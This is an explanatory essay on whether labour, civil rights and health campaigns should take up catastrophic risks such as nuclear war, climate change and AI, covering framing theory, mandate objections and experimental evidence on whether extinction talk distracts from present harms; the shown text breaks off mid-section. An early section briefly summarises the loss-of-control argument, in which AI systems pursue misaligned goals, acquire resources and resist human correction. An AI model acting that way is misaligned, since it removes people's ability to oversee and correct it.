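# Catastrophic Risk and Single-Issue Campaigns: Whether Labour, Civil Rights and Health Advocates Should Take It Up

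## What it means to join a catastrophic risk to a labour, civil rights or health campaign

Trade unions, civil rights organisations and health campaigns work mostly on harms that their members feel now, such as low pay, obstacles to voting or unaffordable medicine. Other groups work on catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that would kill people or ruin their lives on a global scale. The usual examples are nuclear war, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The peace movement has long faced the question of whether these two kinds of campaign should join forces, and groups concerned with AI now face it too. The answer depends largely on which group has to add to its work and on what "joining" means, which can range from signing an open letter to merging two organisations.

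### Catastrophic and existential risk

When the US Congress ordered a federal assessment of threats to civilisation in 2022, it defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction (U.S. Code, *Title 6—Domestic Security*). Many researchers use "existential" more broadly, to include a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects that some people survive. The exact boundary is unsettled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether a definition should be based on lost expected value or on lost potential. Under both the narrow and the broad usage, existential risk is the extreme part of catastrophic risk. A war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global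 catastrophe but not an existential one.

Scientists understand the workings of nuclear war better than those of other catastrophic risks, but even there the chain from cause to harm is long. According to *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025), detonations over cities would start very large fires that send up soot. Soot in the lower atmosphere falls or rains out fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can block sunlight for years. The land would cool, rainfall would change and crop yields would drop, possibly in countries that had taken no part in the war. The report includes no new modelling and stresses that uncertainty accumulates along the chain. How high the smoke would rise, for example, is hard to predict. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided on the climate effects. *Global Catastrophic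 Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which Congress ordered, puts the possible toll at hundreds of millions of direct deaths and billions of indirect ones. The estimates it cites of the chance of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%.

Climate change looks different because most of the harm that scientists confidently expect falls short of a global catastrophe. Willis and colleagues judged that a rise of 2°C was likely and would be catastrophic for particular localities and regions, but not for the whole world. They put the probability of warming above 4°C at less than 1%, but judged that it could be catastrophic. A union or health group can therefore campaign on climate change, for example on heat in warehouses or asthma, without mentioning a threat to civilisation.

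The most divisive AI example is loss of control over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the usual argument. As AI systems become more capable, they also gain agency, roughly the ability to pursue a distant goal through a long series of actions without supervision. Their goals may then conflict with human flourishing, because developers find it hard to instil exactly the goal they want. A developer may reward the wrong thing in training, or the system may learn a goal that fits the training examples but differs from the developer's intention in other situations. Researchers have documented both faults in existing systems. More resources help with almost any goal, so systems with different aims might all try to acquire them. If such a system were also much better than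 people at planning and persuasion, people might be unable to stop or correct it. Each step is open to dispute, and in 2024 Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence for judging how likely an AI catastrophe was. AI systems have become far more capable since then.

### Why unions, civil rights groups and health groups keep a narrow remit

A single-issue campaign is organised advocacy with one defined field of demands, such as wages, voting rights or access to care. The field can be fairly wide. A union may bargain over pay, pensions, shift patterns and protective equipment, and its members will recognise all of these as union business, though they would not automatically see a missile treaty the same way.

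Campaigns limit the subjects they take up partly because people join for a particular issue. A hospital cleaner pays union dues to get a better contract, and may agree with the other cleaners about little else. A civil rights group that protects voters can draw support from people who disagree about defence spending, and a diabetes charity can draw it from people of every party. Each subject an organisation adds gives some of its supporters a reason to leave, or at least to stop turning up.

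The remit also gives members a standard for judging their leaders. Union officers who promised a 5% pay rise and won 2% will have to explain the shortfall at the next election. Members would find it much harder to judge the same officers' work on nuclear policy, where hundreds of organisations and several governments influenced the result.

Visible wins matter for a similar reason. An organisation that has won a pay rise, a court order reopening a polling station, or insurance cover for a drug can point to that win when it asks members to renew their subscriptions. A disarmament group that prevents a nuclear war can't show its members that it did so.

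Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, found that protest participants responded more to messages about everyday life than to abstract, technical or distant ones, and more when a message held a specific person or organisation responsible. The result is weaker evidence about people who don't protest. It suggests that catastrophic risks are harder to campaign on, because they tend to be distant and to have many parties responsible for them. AI may be a partial exception, since a handful of well-known companies build the most powerful systems.

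### Frames and frame bridging

Sociologists use the word "frame" for a campaign's account of a problem, who is to blame for it and what should be done. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of the field, divides framing into diagnosis, a proposed remedy and a reason to act. A union on an understaffed hospital ward might diagnose the problem as management cutting nursing posts to save money, propose a legal minimum number of nurses per patient, and give as reasons to act that patients are at risk and a strike could succeed.

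Campaigns on catastrophic risk have had trouble with more than one of these tasks. Benford, who studied the US nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, found that peace groups disagreed about the diagnosis. Some blamed the defence industry or capitalism, others runaway technology or moral decline, and others the United States, the Soviet Union or both. Giving people a reason to act was also difficult. Activists who dwelt on how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it. They overcame this by appealing to a duty to act whatever the odds. A union organiser seldom needs that appeal, because the employer can grant the union's demand.

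Campaigners often connect two causes by frame bridging, which means linking frames that share some logic but have separate organisations and supporters. The term comes from *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986), which drew on fieldwork in the peace movement, two religious movements and several neighbourhood movements. A nurses' union bridges frames when it argues that money for new warheads is money withheld from hospitals. The union's complaint about underfunding and the peace group's complaint about weapons stay the same, and the argument about the budget connects them. West German activists did something like this on a large scale in the late 1980s, when they tied a campaign against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to the concerns of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. The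 sociologists Gerhards and Rucht, who studied that campaign, proposed that a frame covering more problems can mobilise more kinds of people, provided that the problems are plausibly connected.

Benford and Snow distinguish frame bridging from frame extension, in which an organisation expands its frame beyond its primary interests to include concerns that might matter to potential supporters. A union that added "and we oppose unsafe AI" to its demands, without an argument connecting AI to its members' work, would be extending its frame but doing little bridging. Studies in their review associate extension with internal disputes over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. Leaders do not always control the process. In the US labour movement between 1866 and 1886, constituents extended the movement's frame in ways that some leaders disliked, and the movement became less stable. The later American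 Federation of Labor extended its frame partly in response to market and political pressures.

Successfully bridging two causes does not guarantee a large movement. *Scope Mismatch* (2021), a study of campaigns against US military sites, found that similar bridging strategies went with movements of different scale, and that a campaign could adopt internationalist language and remain local. A joint slogan is therefore poor evidence that two movements have combined their strength.

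### Who takes up whose cause

A group with an immediate cause can take up a catastrophic risk, as when a union campaigns for nuclear disarmament. Or a group formed around a catastrophic risk can take up immediate causes, as when a disarmament group campaigns for better housing. People who debate joining causes often shift between the two. Noam Chomsky, the linguist and political writer, treats nuclear weapons and climate change as linked threats to human survival and describes popular movements around the world mobilising to force governments to deal with them.

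If a nurses' union campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, its members' dues cover the staff time, the debate takes up an afternoon of the annual conference, and a legislator who favours safe staffing but dislikes regulating technology may become harder to approach. If the campaign works, everybody benefits, including people who never paid dues.

A group formed to prevent an AI catastrophe might instead campaign for safe staffing on hospital wards. The benefit would go mainly to nurses and their patients, and the nurses would give up little and might gain an ally. But the group's donors, who gave money to reduce the chance of extinction, would see some of it spent on another cause, and its staff would have fewer hours for preventing a catastrophe. The group might also lose the support of a legislator who worries about AI but opposes staffing rules.

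An objection to a nurses' union taking up AI policy may not apply to an AI group supporting the nurses, or vice versa. If a union should not spend its members' dues on a cause they did not join for, the nurses have a reason to stay out of AI policy, but that has no bearing on whether the AI group should support them. Likewise, proof that the AI group lost focus by taking up the nurses' cause would hardly show that the union should ignore AI.

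Joining also comes in degrees, with costs that generally rise from one to the next:

- In a public statement, an organisation puts its name to a position on the other cause and returns to its own work.
- In a coalition on one demand, organisations that may disagree about almost everything else campaign together for a single measure.
- In a bundled programme, campaigners put demands from different fields into one bill or platform, which others must support or reject as a whole.
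- In a merged organisation, both causes share one leadership, one budget and one membership.

People who say a union should "take up" AI risk may mean any of these. A union that would never consider a merger might sign a letter after one committee meeting.

### "AI ethics" and "AI safety"

Anyone who wants to connect AI's immediate harms to catastrophic risk will find researchers divided. "AI ethics" researchers mostly study harms that systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers, and tend to see their roots in society. "AI safety" researchers have often concentrated on future catastrophe, including loss of control, and tend to treat it as a technical problem. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace much of the dispute to disagreement over whether people will eventually be able to build AI agents that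 they cannot control. The two camps also differ in values. Safety researchers tend to consider the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to put the worst-off first. The dispute became very public in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and critics replied that it drew attention away from existing harms.

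Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between the AI safety and AI ethics camps in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. The separation is less complete than those figures imply. Roytburg and Miller sorted the work by keywords, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both fields, which suggests that many researchers know both vocabularies.

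The labels "ethics" and "safety" are misleading. Concern for people not yet born is an ethical position, as Bristow and colleagues point out, and biased policing software is a safety problem for the people it affects. "Near-term" is also a poor name for discrimination, which will continue for the foreseeable future. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that "AI safety" cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Studies of biased software and of loss of control would then belong to one field and be judged on their merits. Campaigners do not need to wait for researchers to agree on a name. They can already form a coalition on one demand, because Bristow and colleagues found that both camps support many of the same policy proposals.

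## The argument that every campaign should also raise threats to survival

*Internationalism or Extinction* (2020), published by Resilience, is an interview with Chomsky by the editors of his book on nuclear weapons and climate change. He said the threat of extinction should be a "constant focus" of the left's education, organising and activism, and should stay in the background of every other struggle. But he added that it "cannot displace" those struggles, partly because many of them matter a great deal in themselves. He also said that people will not act on a threat to survival until they understand how urgent it is, which in his view depends on a much wider sensitivity to injustice and its roots. He thought organisers had to build that understanding patiently, however little time there was.

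The claim about understanding is a prediction, which Chomsky supported with polls in which half of US Republicans denied that the world was warming and only a quarter thought the president and Congress should make it a high priority. The polls suggest that much of the public was not ready for militant action on the climate, but they don't show that campaigns on wages or racism would make people readier. That claim overlaps with the argument that immediate campaigns build the organisations needed later.

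The claim that other struggles matter in themselves needs no such evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with some of Chomsky's other remarks. He told Kasparian and Vila (2021), in *The Elites Are Fighting a Vicious Class War All the Time*, that unless people deal with the environmental catastrophe soon, "everything else is moot". If that were literally true, the importance of other struggles would hardly be a reason to keep them, and his case for doing so would rest on the prediction.

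He also asks less of each group than "constant focus" might suggest. In a conversation with the sociologist Charles Derber, which ZNetwork published after the 2016 US election, Chomsky argued that the left had to unite because possible extinction overshadowed whatever issue anyone was working on. But he thought individuals should do what they are good at, since nobody can do everything, and should see other people's choices as supporting their own. A tenants' union that never campaigned on missiles could still do what he asks if its members regarded the disarmament movement as an ally.

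The view that every campaign should itself raise threats to survival is more demanding. Its defenders argue that everyone has a stake in survival, that present and future harms have a common cause, or that one remedy would address both. They often move between these arguments in a single speech, although the arguments have different weaknesses.

### Shared stake

In February 1959 Martin Luther King Jr. spoke at the annual dinner of the War Resisters League, a pacifist organisation. According to the King Institute's *Introduction* to a volume of his papers, he asked what social justice would ultimately be worth if Black and white people were merely free to face destruction by atomic war or strontium-90, a radioactive substance in nuclear fallout. Inkstick's *Nuclear Weapons and the Legacy of Dr. King* recounts that he later told an audience of anti-war clergy and lay people it would be "rather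 absurd" to integrate schools and lunch counters without caring whether the world survived. Trade unionists have made a similar argument about climate change. Sharan Burrow, then head of the International Trade Union Confederation, said "There are no jobs on a dead planet" when more than 50 unions signed up to campaign for a global climate agreement, according to the ITUC's *Union leaders announce their commitments to the fight against climate change*.

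Written out, the argument runs:

1. Members can enjoy what their campaign wins only if they are alive and their society still functions.
2. A nuclear war, extreme climate change or an AI catastrophe could kill them or wreck their society.
3. Members therefore have a serious stake in preventing it.
4. An organisation should campaign on anything in which its members have a serious stake.
5. The organisation should therefore campaign against the catastrophe.

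The first premise is true, but it proves less than King's question implies. A patient who gets affordable insulin this year benefits whatever happens in 2050. Later gains lose value in proportion to the chance that a catastrophe comes first. If that chance were 0.5% a year, to take an illustrative figure, it would add up to about 14% over 30 years, and a pension due at the end of that period would keep about 86% of its value. A union member would be foolish to ignore a 14% chance of ruin, or to stop paying into the pension because of it. Later gains would be "moot" only if catastrophe were nearly certain to come first. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war vary so widely that members can reasonably disagree about how much to discount those gains.

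The second premise is better supported for nuclear war than for climate change, since the warming that scientists think likely would not leave a dead planet. Unions don't need the exaggeration, because floods and heat far less severe than that still injure their members and close their workplaces.

The argument fails at the fourth premise. Everyone has a stake in survival, including members of choirs and angling clubs, so having a stake does not determine which organisations should do the work. To show that a particular union should, the argument's defenders would have to add that the union can contribute something useful and that its staff could not do more good by spending the same hours on other work. A hospital union with one policy officer may not meet both conditions if a nearby arms-control group has a dozen specialists.

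One reply is that if every group leaves the work to others, nobody will do it. This is a real problem, but it is a better argument for a modest contribution from each group, perhaps a donation or a signature, than for a separate campaign by each. The strength of the argument also depends on how much others are already doing.

Some groups have leverage or expertise that others lack. Dockers can refuse to load weapons, software engineers can refuse to build a system, and doctors can explain with authority how little a hospital could do after a nuclear attack. This is a much better reason for asking them to act than their stake in survival, which is no greater than anyone else's.

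### Shared cause

The author Naomi Klein made a different case to the founding convention of Unifor, a Canadian union formed from the merger of a car workers' union and an energy and paper workers' union. In her speech, Klein (2013), in *Overcoming ‘Overburden’*, argued that one economic model was attacking both workers and the conditions for life on earth. She called its outlook "extractivism", an approach based on taking without limit from workers' bodies, from society and from the planet. Chomsky similarly refers to "common institutional roots" behind the problems that separate movements work on. The argument is:

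1. The same concentrated power produces the harm that members feel now and the catastrophic risk.
2. Reducing that power would reduce both.
3. Campaigners against the harm and campaigners against the risk therefore have the same opponent, and should fight it together.

Some campaigners have applied this reasoning to AI companies. In 2023 people in the field disagreed sharply about whether language models were crude imitators of text or a step towards superintelligence. Advocates of a broad coalition argued that campaigners did not need to settle the question. On either view, they said, a handful of companies were making decisions that affected everyone, with little oversight, and could have chosen otherwise. Careless use of crude systems was already harming people, and could do so on a vast scale if a government connected one to its nuclear command. A superintelligent system might escape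 control. The advocates concluded that the "AI ethics" and "AI safety" camps were both opposing unaccountable corporate power, and should together demand that the companies slow down or stop.

Critics of that argument replied that the size of the danger affects what campaigners should ask for. If AI could do only limited harm, people might accept it for its benefits, as they accept that wind farms harm some wildlife. If the danger is AI in nuclear command, a ban on that use would be a more precise answer than a halt to research. Stopping research makes more sense if the systems might become uncontrollable. Defenders of the coalition answered that they were addressing people who already thought the risks too high. That is fair, but it means that identifying a common opponent will not by itself persuade anyone who thinks the risks acceptable.

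British socialists had a similar dispute about nuclear weapons in 1980. The historian E. P. Thompson, who did much to revive the British disarmament movement that year, accepted that the arms race might have begun in the rational pursuit of interests, but thought it had since gained a momentum of its own in both the capitalist West and the communist East. In *Notes on Exterminism, The Last Stage of Civilization (Part 2)*, which Verso republished in 2016, he called this condition "exterminism" and argued that it was "a human issue", not a class issue. He thought that only an alliance that included churches, trade unionists, ecologists and East European dissidents could overcome it, and that revolutionary talk about class would merely divide the alliance.

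Harman (1980), in *Marxism and the Missiles*, disagreed. He argued that military competition grew out of economic competition, in the Soviet Union as well as in the West. He accepted that the missiles threatened people of every class, but doubted that every class would fight them, since a stockbroker who opposed the bomb would have to support a movement that would destroy his own profits. To include the Soviet Union, Harman had to treat its state as something like one huge firm. This makes the cause so general that it covers nearly every armed industrial power, which gives a campaigner little help in choosing a demand. His point about the stockbroker is more useful, because an organiser can ask what any proposed ally would lose if the campaign succeeded.

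Even people who accept that capitalism is the shared cause may be unable to make it their target. Chomsky thinks present forms of capitalism virtually guarantee disaster, because they pursue growth and ignore harm to outsiders. But he told Kasparian and Vila that there were only a decade or two to deal decisively with the climate, and that nobody would overthrow capitalism in that time. He said governments would have to solve the problem within a more regulated version of it. A campaigner who agrees with him still needs a demand that an existing government could meet.

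The argument is weaker where members earn their living from the dangerous industry. In March 2019 the presidents of the US mineworkers' and electrical workers' unions wrote to the sponsors of the Green New Deal, a congressional resolution that combined rapid cuts in emissions with a large jobs programme. They wrote on behalf of the energy committee of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* reported that they agreed climate change needed to be addressed but refused to accept proposals that could immediately harm millions of members and their families. They also called the plan "not achievable or realistic", according to the Washington Examiner. A coal miner's wages come from a company that contributes to the catastrophic risk, so reducing that company's power may mean losing the job, at least at first. Thompson had noticed the same pressure on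 unions in the weapons industry.

Such members do not always side with the industry. Friends of the Earth's *Groups Call on AFL-CIO to Support Green New Deal* pointed out that the letter came from only a fifth of the unions on the energy committee. In Canada, the energy and paper workers' union that later joined Unifor had 35,000 members in oil, gas and petrochemicals. According to Common Dreams' *We're Energy Workers and We Oppose the Keystone XL Pipeline* (2013), a speaker for the union told a New York forum in January 2013 that it opposed the Keystone XL oil pipeline and supported moving away from fossil fuels. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that energy workers will always defend fossil fuels, although the union may have given up less than it seems, since a pipeline that takes crude oil to the United States can also take refining work out of Canada.

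A shared cause is most convincing when it is specific. Chomsky gives the example of Tony Mazzocchi, a leader of the US oil, chemical and atomic workers in the early 1970s, whose members were dying from the same pollution that damaged the environment. He also mentions people in Louisiana who cared about the environment but hated the federal environmental agency, because its officials told them not to fish in the river but did nothing about the chemical plants that had poisoned it. Both groups could name the company responsible. But these were campaigns about pollution, and few catastrophic risks have such a clear culprit. AI may come closest, if the company that sells software for monitoring warehouse workers is also trying to build superintelligence.

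### Shared remedy

Campaigners can agree on a demand without agreeing about causes. The argument from a shared remedy has these steps:

1. A particular demand would relieve the harm that members feel now.
2. The same demand would reduce the catastrophic risk by a worthwhile amount.
3. Campaigning for it together would achieve more than campaigning for separate demands.
4. Both groups should therefore campaign for it.

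Much of Klein's speech was a list of such demands, including affordable public transport, energy-efficient housing along the transit lines, and a publicly controlled energy system. She assured the delegates that she was "not calling you to drop anything", because cutting emissions required the public services they were already defending. She also cited a study by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, which compared a C$5 billion pipeline with spending the same sum on transit, building retrofits and renewable energy. The green spending produced three to 34 times as many jobs. Such a wide range suggests that the result depends heavily on the assumptions. A pipefitter in Alberta will also want to know whether any of the new jobs are nearby and pay as well, and he can't learn that from a national total.

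Other items on her list pass one half of the test more easily than the other. Klein argued that raising the pay of carers, teachers and sanitation workers was a climate solution, because their work produces little carbon. Higher pay would certainly help the carers. It would reduce emissions only if it helped shift the economy away from more polluting work, and carers might spend some of the extra money on flights, which would add emissions. A care workers' union has good reason to demand the pay rise anyway, but the climate benefit needs separate proof.

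The result of a carbon tax depends on its design. Chomsky blamed the design of the French version for the yellow vest protests, and argued that a tax could benefit working-class people if the government returned the revenue progressively. Suppose one household is responsible for 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and another for 10, and the tax is $50 a tonne. They pay $100 and $500. If the government keeps the $600, both are worse off. If it pays each household $300, the first gains $200 and the second loses $200, while both still save $50 for every tonne they cut. Poorer households tend to emit less, so most of them would gain, though a poor family with a long drive to work might not.

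Public control of a technology is perhaps the most popular candidate for a shared remedy. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government came close to nationalising the car industry, and Chomsky told ZNetwork that it could have handed the factories to workers and their communities to make public transport equipment. That would have given the workers more security and might have cut emissions. But the new owners could also have voted to keep making cars, which they knew how to build and sell. Nuclear weapons are a stronger counterexample, because governments own them all and the risk remains. A state that took over an AI company might stop it from selling discriminatory hiring software and then order it to build superintelligence faster than a rival state.

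The policies that advocates of an AI coalition have proposed also differ in whom they help. A copyright suit can win money for writers without making a powerful model safer, unless it slows the company down. Competition law can weaken a dominant firm but might leave several smaller ones racing each other. Limits on computing power for training could reduce the risk from future systems but would not help someone whom hiring software has already rejected. Legal liability looks more promising because it would give companies a reason to prevent both small and large harms, though no court could award damages after human extinction. Even where the two camps agree on testing AI systems before release, one may want tests for discrimination and the other tests for loss of control.

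### The mandate objection

Even if a union's leaders find a demand that serves both causes, members can object that they elected those leaders to negotiate pay and conditions. A president who spends dues on nuclear disarmament, or signs a statement about it in the union's name, is using money and authority that members gave for another purpose. Members can raise this objection even if they think disarmament is a good cause. They can also raise it without fearing that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because leaders can exceed their mandate and still do the rest of their job well.

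Leaders might reply that survival is part of any mandate because all members want to survive, but members who share that goal may disagree completely about how to reach it. One may believe that nuclear weapons prevent war and another that they make it likely, so leaders cannot treat a shared wish to survive as consent to unilateral disarmament.

A better reply is to ask the members. Klein told the Unifor delegates that coalitions could not be mere agreements between leaders, and that change had to come from the bottom up, which meant spending money on members' education. She acknowledged that climate change had not traditionally been the members' greatest passion, even though both of the merging unions had good climate policies on paper. Unifor was a new organisation that promised from the start to work with wider social movements, so people who joined later could know what they were joining.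 An established union would have to change its purposes by a vote, and members who lost it would have some grounds for complaint.

Formal approval does not guarantee that members will act. In the first wave of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), around 1960, union leaders such as Frank Cousins of the Transport and General Workers' Union supported it at Labour Party conferences with bloc votes, which a leader casts on behalf of a whole union. One conference passed a resolution against the bomb. According to Harman, too few union members or Labour supporters cared enough to make the party carry it out, or to refuse work for nuclear bases. Harman wanted a movement based in workplaces, which gave him a motive to stress this explanation over others. Still, his account identifies a practical problem with moving ahead of the members, whose willingness to act gave the union its real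 leverage.

The objection is also weaker against small commitments. Few members would call it an abuse of office if their president signed an open letter, but many would object if the president hired three disarmament officers and raised dues to pay for them.

### Alliances with opponents

Chomsky also argues that the threat is urgent enough to justify working with people whose other views one opposes. In a November 2019 interview, *'Make Whatever Alliances You Can'*, the radio journalist David Barsamian asked him whether he would work on the environmental crisis with a misogynist and racist who opposed gay marriage and reproductive rights. Chomsky answered that there was "just no choice". He described an evangelical professor who urged fellow believers to act on global warming so that, when Jesus returned, they could show they had cared for God's creation. He had earlier told ZNetwork that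 the left should work with European right-wingers who opposed confrontation with Russia, and should support Donald Trump's stated wish to reduce tensions. He also recalled that secular leftists and evangelical Christians had worked well together in the 1980s to protect Central American communities from violence.

These examples are easier cases than the one Barsamian asked about. The evangelicals disagreed with Chomsky about religion, but he did not accuse them of wanting to harm anyone in his movement. A civil rights group that allied itself with a racist would be asking its members to work with someone who wanted to take away their rights. The alliance might also give that person respectability that he could later use against them. A successful alliance is more valuable when the threat is urgent, but a particular ally may still bring too few votes or too little influence to outweigh these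 harms.

The policy is also hard to reconcile with the shared-cause argument. If concentrated corporate power lies behind both low wages and the threat to survival, a politician who defends that power contributes to both, and a union that campaigns with him on missiles will probably have to oppose him on wages. Thompson's broad alliance avoids this contradiction because it is based on a shared interest in survival. Such allies can agree on one treaty or law while opposing each other on other issues, as left-right alliances on AI have since tried to do. A civil rights group would still have to decide which partners its members could tolerate, because a general appeal to human survival does not settle that question.

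## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A campaigner who wins leaders and members over to a joint cause may still fear that a subject as dramatic as extinction will push everything else aside. Critics of AI companies make this objection most often. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses at length. Their argument, usually called the distraction argument, goes roughly like this:

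1. Attention, money and political time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes up some of them.
3. Present harms therefore get less.

Talk of extinction distracts from present harms only if the attention, money or time it takes would otherwise have gone to them. An hour that a legislator spends on superintelligence might otherwise have gone to farm subsidies, and a newspaper reader who starts to worry about AI may read more about all its dangers. Extinction risk could still take resources from present harms in a union's budget, where the same money can't be spent twice, even if it doesn't reduce public concern about them, since people can worry about both.

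### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human survival. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

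Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it ("capability"). Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be. The second study therefore asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions. The effects of the extinction headlines were:

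| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
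| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

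The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen, but only one did. In the second study, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed statistical significance after adjustment. This is the best evidence for the distraction argument in the experiments, but in the larger third study the same rating rose slightly. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way in that study, so a true fall of 0.4 is unlikely. Participants in the third study also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, though they rated the impact of the two about equally.

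In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, which is much less exposure than months of news coverage. They could also rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a finance committee must divide a limited budget. The experiments therefore cannot show whether talk of extinction led a foundation to move a grant or a legislature to drop a hearing.

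### Worry and attention

Climate researchers have studied a similar question for longer. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about the environment falls when other worries grow. In surveys, Britons and Americans became less concerned about climate change during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which gave the idea some support.

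The COVID-19 pandemic was a harsher test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, they thought climate change just as serious as before. On the fourth, which asked how serious it was for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% still considered climate change the bigger threat to the world, while 33% chose COVID-19. But people discussed it much less on Twitter, where the share of UK posts containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

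*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. The paper concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention rather than of worry.

Other tests have had less clear results. Climate tweets expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, according to *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), although the link weakened in 2021 and again in 2022. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) review studies that found a small drop in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and a rise in several other European countries. They also describe an experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced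 Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with a message about the climate alone. That result should interest campaigners more than the others, because they choose what their leaflets mention. In Błaszczyk and Dyczek's survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, 52% said the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49% were rather or very worried about personally suffering bad weather linked to climate change within three years. The survey can't show how worried Ukrainians would have been in peacetime, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one terrible threat can use up people's capacity for worry.

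Even where the hypothesis holds, it does little to support the distraction argument. Weber's idea is that an urgent threat close to home displaces a distant one, whereas the distraction argument requires a distant threat to displace harms that people already feel. A nurse working double shifts is unlikely to stop worrying about them because she has read about superintelligence. If she can only worry about so much, she will probably stop worrying about extinction, which is why some people who campaign on extinction fear a broad agenda.

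The finding about attention is more worrying for campaigners against present harms. Newspapers have limited front-page space, so a week of extinction stories could leave these campaigners with less coverage even if readers still cared about bias or low pay. However, COVID-19 and climate change are separate subjects, whereas extinction and biased software are both stories about AI, so a reporter covering one may learn about the other.

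Google searches from 2022 and 2023 allow a rough check. Search interest in extinction from AI jumped in spring 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several prominent researchers issued warnings. A later statistical analysis found that a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software. For most of the other topics and people, the link was indistinguishable from zero. The analyst admitted that the model probably left out other causes, so the figures are weak evidence either way. The copyright result might trouble a writers' union, although searches about copyright grew strongly over the period as a whole.

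### Budgets and legislative time

Grants from two large American foundations show no sign that money moved away from work on present harms in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the wave of publicity about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies present harms, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. The MacArthur Foundation increased its grant to a third such group, AI for the People, from $200,000 to $350,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

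These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not a slower loss. Foundations can take many months to change course, and nobody knows what the groups would have received without the publicity. The grants also provide little evidence about what happens when a union takes up the subject itself. If its only technology officer spends one day a week on superintelligence, the members lose a fifth of that officer's time, unless the work brings in new money or helps with bargaining. The distraction argument is most convincing here, because the organisation can see exactly what it gave up.

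Legislatures fall somewhere between the two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument as a claim about four effects of extinction talk:

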